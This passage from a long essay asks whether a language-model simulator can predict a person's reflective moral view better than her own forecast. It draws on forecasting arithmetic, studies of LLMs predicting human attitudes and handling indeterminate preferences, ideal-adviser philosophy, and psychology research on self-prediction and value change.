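Suppose the group mean is 7 and Ana would finish the month at 1. Her own forecasts would scatter around 1. The averaged forecast would scatter less, but around 4, which is three points too high. Averaging is more accurate on average, but it is less accurate for people more than about 3.5 points from the mean, who make up about 8% of a normally distributed group.

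Ana's forecast of 1 is 6 points from the mean, but that does not show that she is one of the 8%. On these assumptions, most people who forecast 1 have less unusual views and happened to forecast too low. After the month, the views of everyone who forecasts 1 would average 4, and fewer than two in a hundred of them would finish at 1 or below. Predicting 4 for all of them gives a mean squared error of 2, compared with 11 for their own forecasts.

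So equal weighting does badly for people whose views will in fact be extreme and very well for people who merely predict that theirs will be. Until the month is over, nobody can tell from Ana's forecast alone whether she belongs to the first group. Doris describes the same limit with ballots. The totals show that some voters responded to the order of the names, but they can't show which voters did. A trustee who trusts the average can truthfully tell Ana that it works for most people who say what she says, but not that it works for her.

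She can offer specific evidence that she is different. If she remembers the philosophy course that left her unmoved, a good predictor should give her forecast more weight once it has that information. She can also point out that the calculation assumes views cluster around the mean, and moral views may not. If half of her group would end the month near 2 and half near 8, the mean is 5, where almost nobody is. An equal-weight average would turn her forecast of 2 into 3.5, when 2 was probably closer. A more flexible predictor would first estimate which camp she belonged to, so this is a reason to distrust crude averaging, not to restore self-prediction as the upper limit.

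Whoever builds the predictor also chooses which group to place Ana in. People of her age, people of her religion and people who answered forty questions as she did may have three different means, and she could be typical of one group and far from the mean of another.

### How a language model uses other people's answers

A language model learns in training to predict text, including much in which people state opinions, and people who hold one view tend to hold certain others. When the prompt contains Ana's answers, the model's probabilities for her next answer reflect these regularities. The model doesn't look up her nearest neighbours in a table of respondents, and no one sets *w* explicitly or can read its value from the model.

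The simplest regularity would be similarity of wording. A model could predict Ana's answer about future generations by repeating her answer to a nearly identical question, but that would be little use if her transcript never mentions the far future. *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (Ma and Powell, 2025) tested whether a model can do more than this. In the study, 376 American adults rated their agreement with 64 statements on a five-point scale. Many views on unrelated subjects were correlated. For instance, people who wanted the government to prioritise climate change tended to think that more guns are bad for society, with a correlation of 0.58.

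The researchers then gave OpenAI's GPT-4o three or eight of a person's answers and had it predict their answer to another statement. It picked the exact answer about 44 to 45% of the time when the statements it had seen were similar to the new one, and 40 to 42% of the time when they were dissimilar, compared with 29% by chance. Statistical models fitted to the respondents' own data, which the researchers treated as a ceiling, reached 44 to 46% from the dissimilar answers. GPT-4o came close to that ceiling without having seen the data, so it had evidently learned from text how people's attitudes are correlated.

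Ana's opinions about religion or climate policy could therefore help a simulator predict her view of the far future. But Ma and Powell had chosen the dissimilar statements that correlated best with the target, so GPT-4o did not have to identify which answers were informative. Even the fitted models missed more than half of the exact answers. A few opinions leave a lot undetermined, and only the relevant parts of a two-hour interview help.

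GPT-4o also seemed to exaggerate the connections. Correlations between people's actual answers ranged from −0.65 to 0.76, while those calculated from the model's predictions clustered near −1 and 1. Some of this probably comes from asking for a single best guess. Even if a person's view on guns only slightly predicts their view on climate, the best guess about climate may still change whenever the view on guns does, which produces a correlation near 1. But the researchers report that repeated sampling and asking for probabilities made little difference, so the method may not fully explain the exaggeration.

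If a simulator relies too heavily on what usually goes together, its predictions get worse mainly for unusual people. In the earlier example, suppose the predictor gives Ana's forecast a weight of 0.2 and the group mean 0.8. Its mean squared error is 2.72, which still beats self-prediction on average. But it does worse than self-prediction for 22% of the group, up from 8%, and for someone 6 points from the mean, the mean squared error rises from 10 to 23.2. A developer who checked only the average would have little reason to notice the problem.

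*What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) tested how well nine fairly small open-weight models could predict the most recent recorded positions of 5,775 users of Debate.org, an online debating site. The models received either no information about the user, demographic details (such as age, income and religion), the user's earlier positions, or both. The researchers scored them by macro F1, which averages performance on "agree" and "disagree" answers so that a model can't do well by always guessing the more common one. The average scores were 50.5 with no information, 56.0 with demographics, 56.5 with earlier positions and 57.8 with both.

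The results varied by topic. Demographics helped a good deal with politics and religion, and earlier positions then added comparatively little. For sports and entertainment it was the other way round. On some topics, adding a second kind of information made the predictions worse. It isn't obvious which pattern a question about future generations would follow. If it followed the pattern for religion, a simulator might base much of its prediction of Ana's view on demographic facts she shares with millions of people.

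These gains are modest, but larger models may do better, since the best of the nine reached 63.5. The test also differs from Ana's case because the models used older positions to predict newer ones, usually on different topics, so a correct prediction did not require anyone to have changed their mind. A simulator can't predict how a belief will change after a month of argument just from which beliefs tend to occur together. It also needs records of people changing their minds, or an assumption that people move towards the views that usually accompany their other ones. Resemblance can also fail to help. Morris and colleagues found that observers who were demographically similar to the person they were judging were no more accurate about how that person chose.

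### Whose opinion fills the gaps

Ana's 80% could be the majority's opinion or the model's default answer, since simulators fell back on both in the earlier tests on personality questionnaires.

Filling a gap with the model's default can be worse than filling it with the majority's opinion. The weighted average uses the majority's opinion, and this reduces error on average if the weight is right. The model's default may have no connection with people like Ana, since it can depend on whose writing was in the training data and on how the developer later tuned the model's answers. Suppose the group mean is 7 but the model's default is 9. Averaging Ana's forecast with 9 instead of 7 raises the mean squared error from 2 to 3. If the default is about 2.8 points from the group mean, the error is back to 4 and the simulator provides no benefit.

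A developer can check whether a prediction depends on a person's data by also running the model without any information about the person, as Malone and colleagues did in the first of their four conditions. They regard predictions made this way as reflecting general expectations about people that the model picked up in training. If the model gives 80% both with and without Ana's data, the data may have changed nothing. But one match proves little, because Ana might be typical. The developer has to repeat the comparison for many people and see whether the forecasts vary as much as the people do.

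The most revealing questions are those on which the majority, the model's default and the person all differ. Suppose most of Ana's group agree with a statement, the model answers "neither agree nor disagree" when given no information about her, and Ana disagrees. If researchers withhold her answer and the simulator predicts that she agrees, it is probably following the majority, whereas if it predicts the neutral answer, it is probably using its default. Its errors across many such questions would show which fault is more common. Scoring people with minority opinions separately would also reveal errors that an overall average hides.

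Ana could ask for a more direct check on the forecast about her. The developer could replace her interview with one from someone who disagrees with her about most things, keep the question the same, and see whether the 80% changes. He could also give her interview to models from different developers. If their forecasts for her differ in the same direction as the answers they give without any information about her, the models' defaults are probably influencing the forecasts.

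These checks all concern where a forecast comes from, but a forecast that ignores Ana could still be correct. If 95% of people finish the month accepting equal weight, whatever they believed at the start, a simulator that predicted this for everyone would be right about most of them. It might well be right about Ana too, even though it used nothing from her interview.

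## Whether there is one reflective view to predict

The calculations with *v* assumed that Ana would end her month with one particular view. But the view she reaches might depend on which book she opens first, who is in her discussion group, and what counts as careful thought. If so, "what Ana would believe on reflection" could describe several views, and there might be no answer to whether her forecast or the simulator's is more accurate.

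### The fully informed adviser

Philosophers ran into this problem while trying to define what is good for a person. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, explains why they turned to better-informed desires. A thirsty man would stop wanting his drink if he learned that it was poison, and an onlooker who wants to see a man hanged would change his mind if he learned that the man was the defence attorney. The informed desire seems better in both cases, so the full information accounts mentioned earlier define a person's good by informed desires.

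A post on the forum LessWrong, co-written by the user crazy88, illustrates a problem with defining a person's good as what she would want if she were fully informed. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her already knows the time and has no wish to look. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton avoided this problem by defining a person's good as what a fully and vividly informed version of him, free of errors in reasoning, would want his actual self to want. Philosophers call theories of this kind ideal adviser theories because the informed self acts as an adviser.

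A theory like this would make a person's good a matter of fact that she and everyone else could get wrong. *Moral Realism* (Railton, 1986) notes that most people now find it hard to imagine what facts could make moral judgements true. If the same approach worked for Ana's moral views, there would be a definite fact for her and the simulator to disagree about. But Railton was defining a person's good, and Ana's question is about what other people are owed. The objections to his theory affect her case only where they cast doubt on whether there is a single informed standpoint.

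Rosati objects first that a person may not care what her adviser wants. As Norlin explains the argument, an adviser needs empathy to understand how a woman's friends feel when she freely points out their faults. If the woman lacks that empathy, she may not care about the adviser's wishes, much as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary self who loves chocolate would.

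Rosati also doubts that the idea of such an adviser is coherent. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness, unlike choosing a flavour of ice cream, determines what a person will be able to appreciate. An adviser who fully appreciated both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own with which to prefer either. Norlin replies that this makes the adviser hard to imagine but doesn't prove her impossible. He adds that the arguments apply only to theories that require complete information, and that Rosati might accept a theory that required only what the person is capable of knowing. Ana's month of reading requires only information she is capable of knowing, so Rosati's arguments don't show that Ana has no reflective view to predict.

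The philosopher David Sobel's objection about "too many voices" is harder for Ana to avoid. People's outlooks change over time, so idealising Ana at thirty and at fifty could produce two advisers who disagree, and choosing one age over the other seems arbitrary. Sobel also asks how a single adviser could compare lives that nobody can judge without living them. The adviser would have to live each in turn, with her memory wiped in between, and then recover all the memories at once. Sobel thinks that remembering a life this way might be very unlike living it, and that the process might drive her insane. His more general complaint, quoted in Murphy (1999), is that the limits these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Ana's concern for her family, for example, is that of someone who can't attend to billions of people at once, and it isn't obvious that a being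 without that limit would be a better-informed Ana.

crazy88 and the post's other author suggest a partial solution, inspired by Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament. Someone would simulate many versions of a person, developed from different ages and along different paths, and have them vote and trade with one another. The authors offer this as a way of learning roughly what a person values, not as a definition of it, so it doesn't have to be perfect. It removes the need to choose one adviser, but somebody still has to decide who gets a seat and how the voting works. If sixty versions of Ana favoured equal weight and forty opposed it, a majority vote would yield equal weight, while a bargain might yield a compromise that none of the hundred believed.

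### Choosing how to idealise

Carlsmith asks which procedure should produce the idealised self. He contrasts people with an imaginary robot whose goal, maximising paperclips, is written in a known place in its program. Engineers could make the robot more intelligent and check that the goal had stayed the same. People's beliefs, wishes and habits are too tangled for such a check. The procedure is supposed to turn the tangle into coherent values, so nobody can check its output against values that were already there.

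One of Carlsmith's examples is a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that the novel would make him an egoist too. After reading it, he would say it had shown him a more compelling way to live, but beforehand he might call it brainwashing. Carlsmith notes that the altruist can know exactly what he would believe afterwards and still not know whether to trust the change. A simulator could therefore predict the altruist's later view perfectly, and that would not settle whether it was his reflective view.

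Even giving everyone full information may not be a neutral procedure, because people who learn the same facts in a different order may end up with different values. The facts also don't settle how much weight to give a strong intuition against a simple principle. The person could choose the procedure himself, but he may be torn about that too, or choose badly. Leaving the choice to his idealised self is circular, like telling a group that disagrees about voting rules to vote on them using the best rule. If a procedure produces someone who approves of it, that is weak evidence in its favour, because effective brainwashing would do the same. Zhuang (2025) raises a related difficulty for Railton, arguing that his account is either circular or makes it hard to explain why its results should carry any weight with the person.

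Choosing a procedure therefore requires a value judgement about which influences on a person are good. Someone who admires detachment would want Ana to think about future people calmly and in the abstract, while someone who thinks detachment hides what matters would want her to imagine their lives vividly. Each could object that the other's procedure would make Ana biased.

Carlsmith allows that reasonable procedures for reflection might converge, and that even if they don't, his plausible idealised selves would agree on some things, such as not devoting his resources to eating bricks. But he denies that any of these selves has authority over him unless he chooses to grant it.

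### Preferences made on the spot

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) draws on work by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff, who argue that people often have no ready-made preference about an unfamiliar question and construct one from their looser values. Before her interview, Ana may have had no view on exactly how much weight far-future people should get.

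Blair and colleagues built a system that helps people with this construction. Their first study used a simple computer world in which characters owned separate orchards, and 21 people judged whether a character collecting apples was behaving respectfully. A language model guessed which features of the behaviour each person was relying on and suggested others to consider, and the person responded. A second study used the same method with nine people and ethical dilemmas involving a self-driving car. A language model then used each person's dialogue to predict their judgements of 50 scenarios. It was 9 to 12% more accurate than a similar method without the reflective dialogue.

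The participants judged those 50 scenarios after the dialogue, which may have revealed standards they already had or given them new ones to apply. Either could explain the improvement. If the model had suggested other features, some participants might have settled on a different idea of respect. Each person went through only one dialogue, so the study can't show whether this would have happened.

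A constructed answer can still be stable. Most people asked to add 38 and 47 work out the answer on the spot, and they would get 85 by any sound method. Ana's view could be equally stable if her looser values all favour the same conclusion. In the tuition-fee experiments described earlier, by contrast, the opposition students reported depended on which question they answered first.

### Whether reflection improves a view

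People want to know Ana's reflective view because they expect it to be better than her present one. But the philosopher Hilary Kornblith claims that examining our own beliefs is "almost useless for improving our reliability" (quoted in Nagel 2024, *Reflection, confabulation, and reasoning*). He thinks reflection usually confirms what people already believed and makes them more confident without making them more accurate.

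If Kornblith is right, Ana's different routes of reflection might well lead to the same view, because each would leave her believing what she already believes, only more confidently. Her "no" would then be a very accurate prediction, but nobody would have much reason to prefer her reflective view to her current one.

Nagel agrees that reflection works worst when something has already gone wrong, and illustrates this with OpenAI's 2023 language model GPT-4. She asked it how many pizzas to order for a school tournament. When it worked through the problem in steps, it reached the correct answer, 39. When she made it answer in one short sentence, it gave 61. She then asked it to explain, and it made further mistakes and ended at 64, apparently because the premature answer had spoiled its later reasoning.

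She is more optimistic about other kinds of thinking. Training people to resist tempting wrong answers helped them with problems that invite such answers, while twenty-minute tutorials on logic and probability didn't. Group discussion also improves reasoning across cultures and age groups, provided that the members disagree, because people test other people's arguments more strictly than their own. Ana's month would expose her to new arguments and people who disagree with her, so it is more likely to improve her reasoning than the private self-examination that Kornblith criticises.

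Most of this evidence comes from problems with correct answers that researchers can check. Nagel knows that GPT-4's second route went wrong because the right number of pizzas is 39. If the question about far-future people also has a correct answer, and Ana would reach different conclusions by different routes, then some of those routes lead her to a wrong answer, and a better month of reflection might correct that. If the question has no correct answer, her conclusions could differ without any of the routes being wrong.

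### Sixty orders out of a hundred

Suppose Ana could read the month's texts in a hundred reasonable orders, and she would answer yes after 60 of them and no after the other 40. Half the orders begin with the arguments for equal weight and half with the objections.

| What Ana reads first | Orders ending at yes | Orders ending at no |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments for equal weight | 45 | 5 |
| Objections to equal weight | 15 | 35 |
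| All orders | 60 | 40 |

A correct forecast would describe this pattern, including how much Ana's answer depends on what she reads first. If someone picks the reading order at random, the best single probability for yes is 60%. If she will start with the objections, it is 30%. A forecaster who knew the exact order and the conclusion it led to could say yes or no.

An unqualified "yes, she would accept equal weight on reflection" is wrong for 40 of the orders. It could also lead a trustee to treat Ana's present doubts as a mistake that reading would correct, when equally reasonable reading in those 40 orders would confirm them. An unqualified "no" is misleading in the same way and is wrong for more of the orders.

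This 60% means something different from the earlier 65%, which was the share of people like Ana who came to accept equal weight. The reading order might not have affected what any of them concluded. If so, learning more about Ana could move a forecast close to 0% or 100%. Here, even a complete record of Ana's mind would leave the figure at 60% until somebody chose the order of her reading.

The figure also depends on which orders count as reasonable. A teacher who believes that students should understand a view before they hear it attacked would reject every order that begins with the objections, and the share ending at yes would rise to 90%. A teacher who worries that students are persuaded by whichever case they hear first might insist on starting with the objections, and the share would fall to 30%. The simulator's 80% would be right if five out of every six months began with the arguments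 for equal weight. The teachers disagree about what makes reflection fair, and neither has made a mistake about Ana.

Ana may also know which order she would follow. If she usually reads the critics first, her "no" is right for 35 of the 50 orders she might realistically take. Even on the agentialist view, she couldn't settle her conclusion in advance, but she can choose what to read first, and in this example that choice moves her chance of ending at yes from 30% to 90%. Her forecast may therefore be partly a plan. It could also influence the plan without her noticing, because if she expects to remain unconvinced, she may see little point in starting with the other side's arguments.

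This advantage has a limit. If Ana started with the critics because she knew they would lead her to answer no, she would be using the reading order to choose her conclusion, and would no longer be spending the month reflecting with an open mind. Hearing the simulator's forecast might also influence the order she chose.

### When the record does not settle the answer

A simulator could report that Ana's view depends on the route she takes, but language models often fail to recognise when a question has no determined answer. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave sets of ranked preferences to four models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet) and asked questions about the rankings. The rankings determined the answers to some questions but not others. The models did much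 worse on the questions without a determined answer, with accuracy close to zero in several settings, mostly because they gave a definite answer when they should have said there wasn't one.

Suppose a person ranks four items, and one bundle contains her first and fourth choices while another contains her second and third. The ranking doesn't show which bundle she would prefer. In such comparisons, all four models almost always chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even when that was its only item and the other bundle had twenty. Their answers rarely mentioned that this was an assumption. Letting the models write code didn't help, because they built the assumption into the program.

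A simulator might treat Ana's interview in a similar way. If the transcript showed that she cares most about her family and somewhat less about fairness and about strangers' suffering, the simulator might predict her view of the far future from her concern for her family alone. But nothing she said shows whether that concern would outweigh the other two combined.

The models also made the opposite mistake. When the researchers stated only some of a person's comparisons, GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B often concluded that two items were incomparable even though the statements connected them. Offering the answer "there is not enough information to decide" made Gemini better at detecting open questions, but on some tasks it led Claude to choose that answer when the question wasn't open. So a developer who lets the simulator answer "it depends" also has to check that it gives this answer when it should,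 and only then.

These were artificial rankings rather than moral views, and the developers have since released newer models. Information missing from the record is also different from an answer that doesn't exist. In the example of the hundred orders, Ana would have no single reflective view even if the simulator knew everything about her. Hosseini and colleagues came closer to this case in some of their other problems, where they asked the models to pair up the two sides of a market so that no two participants from different pairs would find each other at least as good as their assigned partners. This can be impossible when participants rank some partners equally, and the models often failed to recognise when it was. When the researchers let the models reply that no solution existed, they recognised more of the impossible cases but also gave this reply when there was a solution.

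### Testing for convergence

Many questions about Ana may still have a stable answer. In all hundred orders, she might end up believing that far-future people count for something and that it would be wrong to poison their water for a trivial benefit today, with the order affecting only whether she believes they count equally. An unqualified yes would then be a correct forecast for the first two beliefs. How many of her views are this stable is an empirical question.

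Researchers can't fairly test both reading orders on Ana, because she would remember the first month during the second. But they could recruit several hundred people and assign the reading orders at random. Suppose 90% of those who start with the arguments for equal weight end up answering yes, compared with 30% of those who start with the objections. If the groups are otherwise alike, the reading order decides the conclusion for at least 60% of people.

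Equal results would be harder to interpret. If 60% of each group finished at yes, the order might have affected no one, or it might have affected as many as 80% of people, with changes in opposite directions cancelling out. The researchers would therefore need to follow individuals through a second month, with the texts in the other order and new discussion partners. If people who had ended the first month far apart then moved closer together, they had probably disagreed because they hadn't finished reflecting. The researchers should also question some participants twice without a second month of reading, to measure how much answers vary anyway.

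A lasting gap could mean that the two routes lead to different but equally stable views, or that people became attached to whatever they concluded first, as Kornblith would expect. Varying more than the order would make the test more informative. Some participants could read alone and others in groups, and some could study abstract arguments while others read detailed accounts of individual lives. If people reached the same view by all these routes, it would matter much less for that question which kind of reflection was best.

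It would be easier to run a simulated Ana through all hundred orders. But if every run ended in yes, the agreement might reflect the model's default answer rather than anything about Ana. The six models that simulated the Korean nuclear panel also agreed with one another, and all were wrong.

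## How well people foresee their own later views

Even if Ana's month would lead to the same view whatever she read first, she might not be able to predict that view. Psychologists have compared many self-predictions with what later happened, though mostly for things that are easier to check than a moral view, such as whether people vote or whether their relationships last. In several of these tests, a stranger given a few facts predicted the outcome as well as the person did, which suggests that self-prediction is not a demanding benchmark.

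### Forecasts of conduct

Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, describes a study in which 90% of the eligible students in a large psychology class said they would vote in the coming US presidential election. Each told another student a few relevant things, such as how interested they were in the election. The other students used this information to predict that 67% would vote, and 61% did. So at least 29% of the eligible students wrongly predicted that they would vote.

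Dunning and his colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked people about buying a daffodil for a cancer charity and about cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player is tempted to betray the other, although both do better if neither betrays the other.

| Conduct | Predicted for oneself | Predicted for others | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 90% | 67% | 61% |
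| Buying a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperating in the game | 84% | 64% | 61% |

People were also too optimistic about others, but by much less. The pattern may depend on culture. At a summer school on Mallorca, children from more individualist countries such as Britain gave away far fewer sweets than they had predicted, while children from more collectivist countries such as Spain on average gave away as many as they had predicted.

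All the errors in the table are predictions that were too favourable to the person making them, so they are harder to apply to Ana. If she thinks equal concern for future people is the more admirable view, this kind of optimism would push her towards predicting yes. She predicts no, so if her forecast is wrong, optimism is probably not the reason.

### Getting the order right and getting the level right

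The students who said they would vote may have been much more likely to vote than those who said they wouldn't. If so, their forecasts ranked people well, even though they predicted far too much voting overall. Researchers usually measure ranking with a correlation, which is 1 when forecasts and outcomes rise together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship. In one of the voting studies, people's forecasts about themselves had a correlation of 0.51 with what they did, and forecasts by peers who knew five facts about them had a correlation of 0.48. In a 2012 paper, Dunning and Helzer found much the same with exam results. Peers with little information made forecasts that correlated with outcomes about as well as people's own forecasts did, and the peers were less over-optimistic.

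A forecaster can rank people's later views well but predict their levels badly. In an invented example, Ana and four friends predict where they will stand on equal weight after the month, on the earlier scale from 0 to 10. An outsider who knows only the group's usual average predicts 5 for everyone.

| Person | Own forecast | Outsider's forecast | View after the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 5 | 3 |
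| Ben | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Chloe | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Dev | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Ella | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The friends' own forecasts put all five in the right order, but each is 2 points too low. The outsider can't tell the friends apart and still has the smaller error, because

mean squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

This is 4 + 0 = 4 for the friends' own forecasts and 0 + 2 = 2 for the outsider's. The level also matters for yes-or-no questions. If a score above 5 counts as yes, Dev and Ella both predicted no but ended at yes.

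Someone who had seen this pattern in earlier groups could add 2 to each friend's forecast and get all five exactly right. Adding the same number to each of the outsider's forecasts would not help the outsider tell Ana from Ella. A simulator that beats self-prediction only on level may therefore be using no information about individuals except that people like them tend to err in one direction. The weighted average discussed earlier assumed unbiased forecasts, so a predictor would have to remove any such bias before averaging.

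People don't always correct their own predictions, even with practice. *Unskilled and optimistic* describes competitive bridge players who predicted their results before each session and received accurate feedback afterwards. They knew how good they were compared with other players and remembered their past results without bias, yet they kept making overconfident predictions.

People's ratings of themselves can also fail to rank them correctly. The Association for Psychological Science's *Know Thy Self* reports a 1989 study in which surgical residents' ratings of their own skill had virtually no correlation with their results in a training exam, while ratings by their peers and supervisors correlated strongly. The peers and supervisors worked with the residents, so they knew far more than five facts about them.

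### Whether it helps to know one's own intentions

People can know their own intentions and still predict their future less accurately than others do. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Predictions about Dating Relationships* (1999), MacDonald and Ross had university students, their roommates and their parents rate the quality of the students' relationships and predict how long they would last. The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists Explore Why Relationships Last* (1997) reports that there were 74 students and that the researchers checked on the couples after six months and again a year later. The students were more confident than the observers but less accurate, and the roommates were the most accurate.

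The students made the worst forecasts even though they had the best information. Their ratings of how good the relationship was were better predictors of whether it would last a year than their parents' or roommates' ratings. Macmillan Learning, a textbook publisher, describes a more extreme case from an earlier survey of 137 people applying for marriage licences. They accurately estimated that half of marriages end in divorce, but most put their own chance of divorce at zero.

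A forecaster might likewise learn more from Ana's account of her present thinking than from her prediction. If she says she has never found a good reply to one argument for equal weight, that may be better evidence than her "no." Outsiders shouldn't be too confident either. Gordon, Thorson and colleagues say in *Toward a Science of Relationship Forecasting* that after decades of research on what helps relationships on average, accurate predictions about specific couples remain hard to make.

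Dunning thinks people rely too heavily on their intentions and aspirations when they predict their own behaviour. Students predicting their own exam results give too much weight to the score they are aiming for, but when they predict someone else's, they look at past scores, which works better. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, found that people underestimate how long their own tasks will take but not how long other people's will. When they predict their own times, they imagine carrying out their plan and give too little weight to how long similar tasks took before.

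Intentions can also make people overlook the effect of circumstances. In another study that Dunning describes, students considered whether they would help a research assistant pick up spilled jigsaw pieces. They expected other students' rate of helping to fall from 72% when alone to 50% in a group of three, but put their own chance of helping at about 90% in both cases. When the researchers staged the accident, 50% of people who were alone helped, compared with 23% of people in a group. The students had overestimated how helpful others were, but the drop they predicted for others, 22 points, was close to the real drop of 27.

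This is a more serious problem for Ana's forecast than over-optimism. Her month includes a discussion group, and she might agree that a persuasive leader would sway most people, yet not account for that influence when she predicts her own views.

Ana's plan to do the reading is some evidence that she will do it, although research on planning suggests that she will get through less than she expects. Her intentions help much less in predicting what she will conclude, which she has to leave open. Osberg and Shrauger (1986), in *Self-Prediction*, found that people predict themselves better when they consider their general dispositions and their own base rates, meaning how often they have done something before. Ana could list the last ten serious challenges to her moral views that she read and count how many changed her mind. That record would improve her forecast, and it would be just as useful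 to a simulator if she shared it.

### Asking someone who has been through it

Ana could also ask someone who has already done the month of reading. Gilbert and colleagues (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, tested this approach for predicting feelings. Female undergraduates predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some had seen the man's profile and photograph, and others had seen only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him. According to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, seeing the other woman's report halved the gap between predicted and actual enjoyment.

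In a second experiment, 88 students predicted how they would feel if a reader of a story they had written assigned them to an unflattering personality type. Some read full descriptions of the possible types, and others learned only how one other student had felt about getting the unflattering one. Knowing the other student's reaction reduced the error in their predictions by 63%. Few people expected this, and after the speed dates, 75% of the women believed that the profile and photograph would have helped them more.

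The speed-dating result comes from a small sample. Gilbert and colleagues count 25 women, while National Geographic reports that 33 took part. The other eight may be the women who were the first to meet each of the eight men, and so would have had no earlier report to read.

Participants in both experiments made their own predictions, whichever kind of information they had, so the experiments compare two sources of evidence and don't test whether an outsider forecasts better than the person does. They suggest that Ana would predict her own later views better if she asked people who had been through the month, but that she probably wouldn't think to ask them.

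The approach may work less well for moral views. Gilbert says it works because people largely agree about what is pleasant and painful, and friends and neighbours agree even more. But similar people can disagree on moral questions. In the invented group of 200 people like Ana, 65% came to accept equal weight. If she asked one of them at random, and nothing else linked their conclusions, that person's conclusion would match hers only about 55% of the time (0.65² + 0.35²), so she would need to ask many of them.

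### Forecasts of changing values

Research on values comes closer to Ana's question. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) had 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 rate the importance of ten basic values, such as success and security. Some then answered as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to answer ten years later. The researchers compared each age group's forecasts with the recollections of people ten years older, so that both described the same decade of life. People predicted less change than the older group remembered. The gap was smaller at older ages but still present among those over 50. The researchers found the same for preferences. The gap also appeared for personality, but it was about the same size at every age. Together, the studies covered more than 19,000 people.

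Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objects that Quoidbach and colleagues never followed anyone over time. People may have exaggerated how much they used to differ, in which case their memories were wrong and not their forecasts. For personality, the researchers had tried to rule this out using a separate survey that measured 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. The agreement between the two sets of answers was 0.52, where a higher number means less change. In their own study, it was 0.51 between current and remembered personality, and 0.65 between current and predicted personality. People seemed to remember the right amount of change and to predict too little. But the survey used a different questionnaire, and the researchers made no such comparison for values.

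Jarrett also points out that people may expect to change without knowing in which direction. Suppose a man rates the importance of security at 5, and his rating in ten years is equally likely to be 3 or 7. His best single forecast is 5, which the study would record as no change, yet he is certain to move by 2 points. In general, if *x* is his present rating and *Y* his later one,

|E(*Y*) − *x*| ≤ E|*Y* − *x*|

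where E means the average over what might happen. The left side is the change implied by his best forecast and the right side is the change he should expect to undergo. The left side is smaller whenever he might move either way. A thousand people like him could all forecast as well as possible and still appear to suffer from the illusion.

The researchers partly dealt with this by asking 1,163 people how much they had changed "as a person" over the past ten years, or would change over the next ten. People could answer without naming a direction of change, and they still predicted less change than others remembered. But this comparison again relies on memory.

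Ana could likewise answer "no" while thinking she might change her mind. If she thinks the month has a 45% chance of converting her, "no" is still her best one-word answer. She and the simulator would then differ by 35 percentage points rather than contradict each other outright, so anyone comparing their predictions should ask her for a probability.

Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, followed 155 college students over a year and 203 graduating students over the four months around graduation. Participants rated their personality and ten values, predicted how they would answer next time, and then answered again. The graduating students also took a short general knowledge test on both occasions and predicted their scores. On average across all the measures, people changed 0.72 standard deviations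 more than they had predicted and improved 0.22 standard deviations less.

People's uncertainty about which way they will change could explain some of the first result but not the second. If uncertainty were the only problem, their predictions should be too optimistic about as often as too pessimistic. The personality ratings from the year-long study show which way people's predictions erred.

| Group | Predicted change | Actual change |
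|---|---|---|
| 78 students whose ratings fell overall | +3.62 | −12.25 |
| 77 students whose ratings rose overall | +7.73 | +13.07 |

On a 100-point scale, students forecast an average rise of nearly 6 points, but the average actual change was close to zero. Students who improved had predicted somewhat more improvement than students who declined, so the forecasts contained some information about who would improve. But the two groups' forecasts differed by only 4 points, while their actual changes differed by 25. For values, too, people who declined made larger errors than people who improved.

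Part of this apparent change may be random inconsistency in how people answer, which nobody could have predicted. In a separate sample, people's answers to the five-question personality measure had a correlation of about 0.80 with their answers only two weeks later, compared with 0.92 for a ten-question measure. The ten-question measure was also the exception to the finding that people underestimate how much they will change.

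The researchers also counted higher importance ratings for values as improvements, because a separate group of people had said they would be pleased by an increase in almost all of the values. Someone who thought hard and decided that achievement mattered less would therefore count as having declined. The overall pattern was the same when the graduating students judged for themselves which changes were for the better, but neither method measures whether anyone's values became more considered.

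People seem to regard others as more changeable than themselves. In *You'll change more than I will*, Renoult, Kopp and colleagues had 134 young adults rate on a seven-point scale how much they and a typical peer liked various things now and would like them at 70. For things associated with the young, such as Top 40 music, participants expected their own liking to fall from 4.88 to 3.34 and the peer's to fall from 5.56 to 3.31. They expected to like these things about as much as the peer would at 70, but believed their current liking was already closer to that level. For things associated with the old, such as bridge, they expected the peer's liking to change more than their own and to end up higher. The researchers didn't follow anyone to 70, so the study can't show whether participants were wrong about themselves or about their peers.

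### How much of this applies to a considered moral view

Some of the errors may not carry over to Ana's forecast. Voting takes effort on a particular day, and many people who fully intend to vote never do. Nobody fails to hold a belief for that reason, so over-optimism about conduct is weak evidence about whether people mispredict their moral views. Neglecting the influence of other people seems more likely to carry over, because discussion and persuasion make up much of the month.

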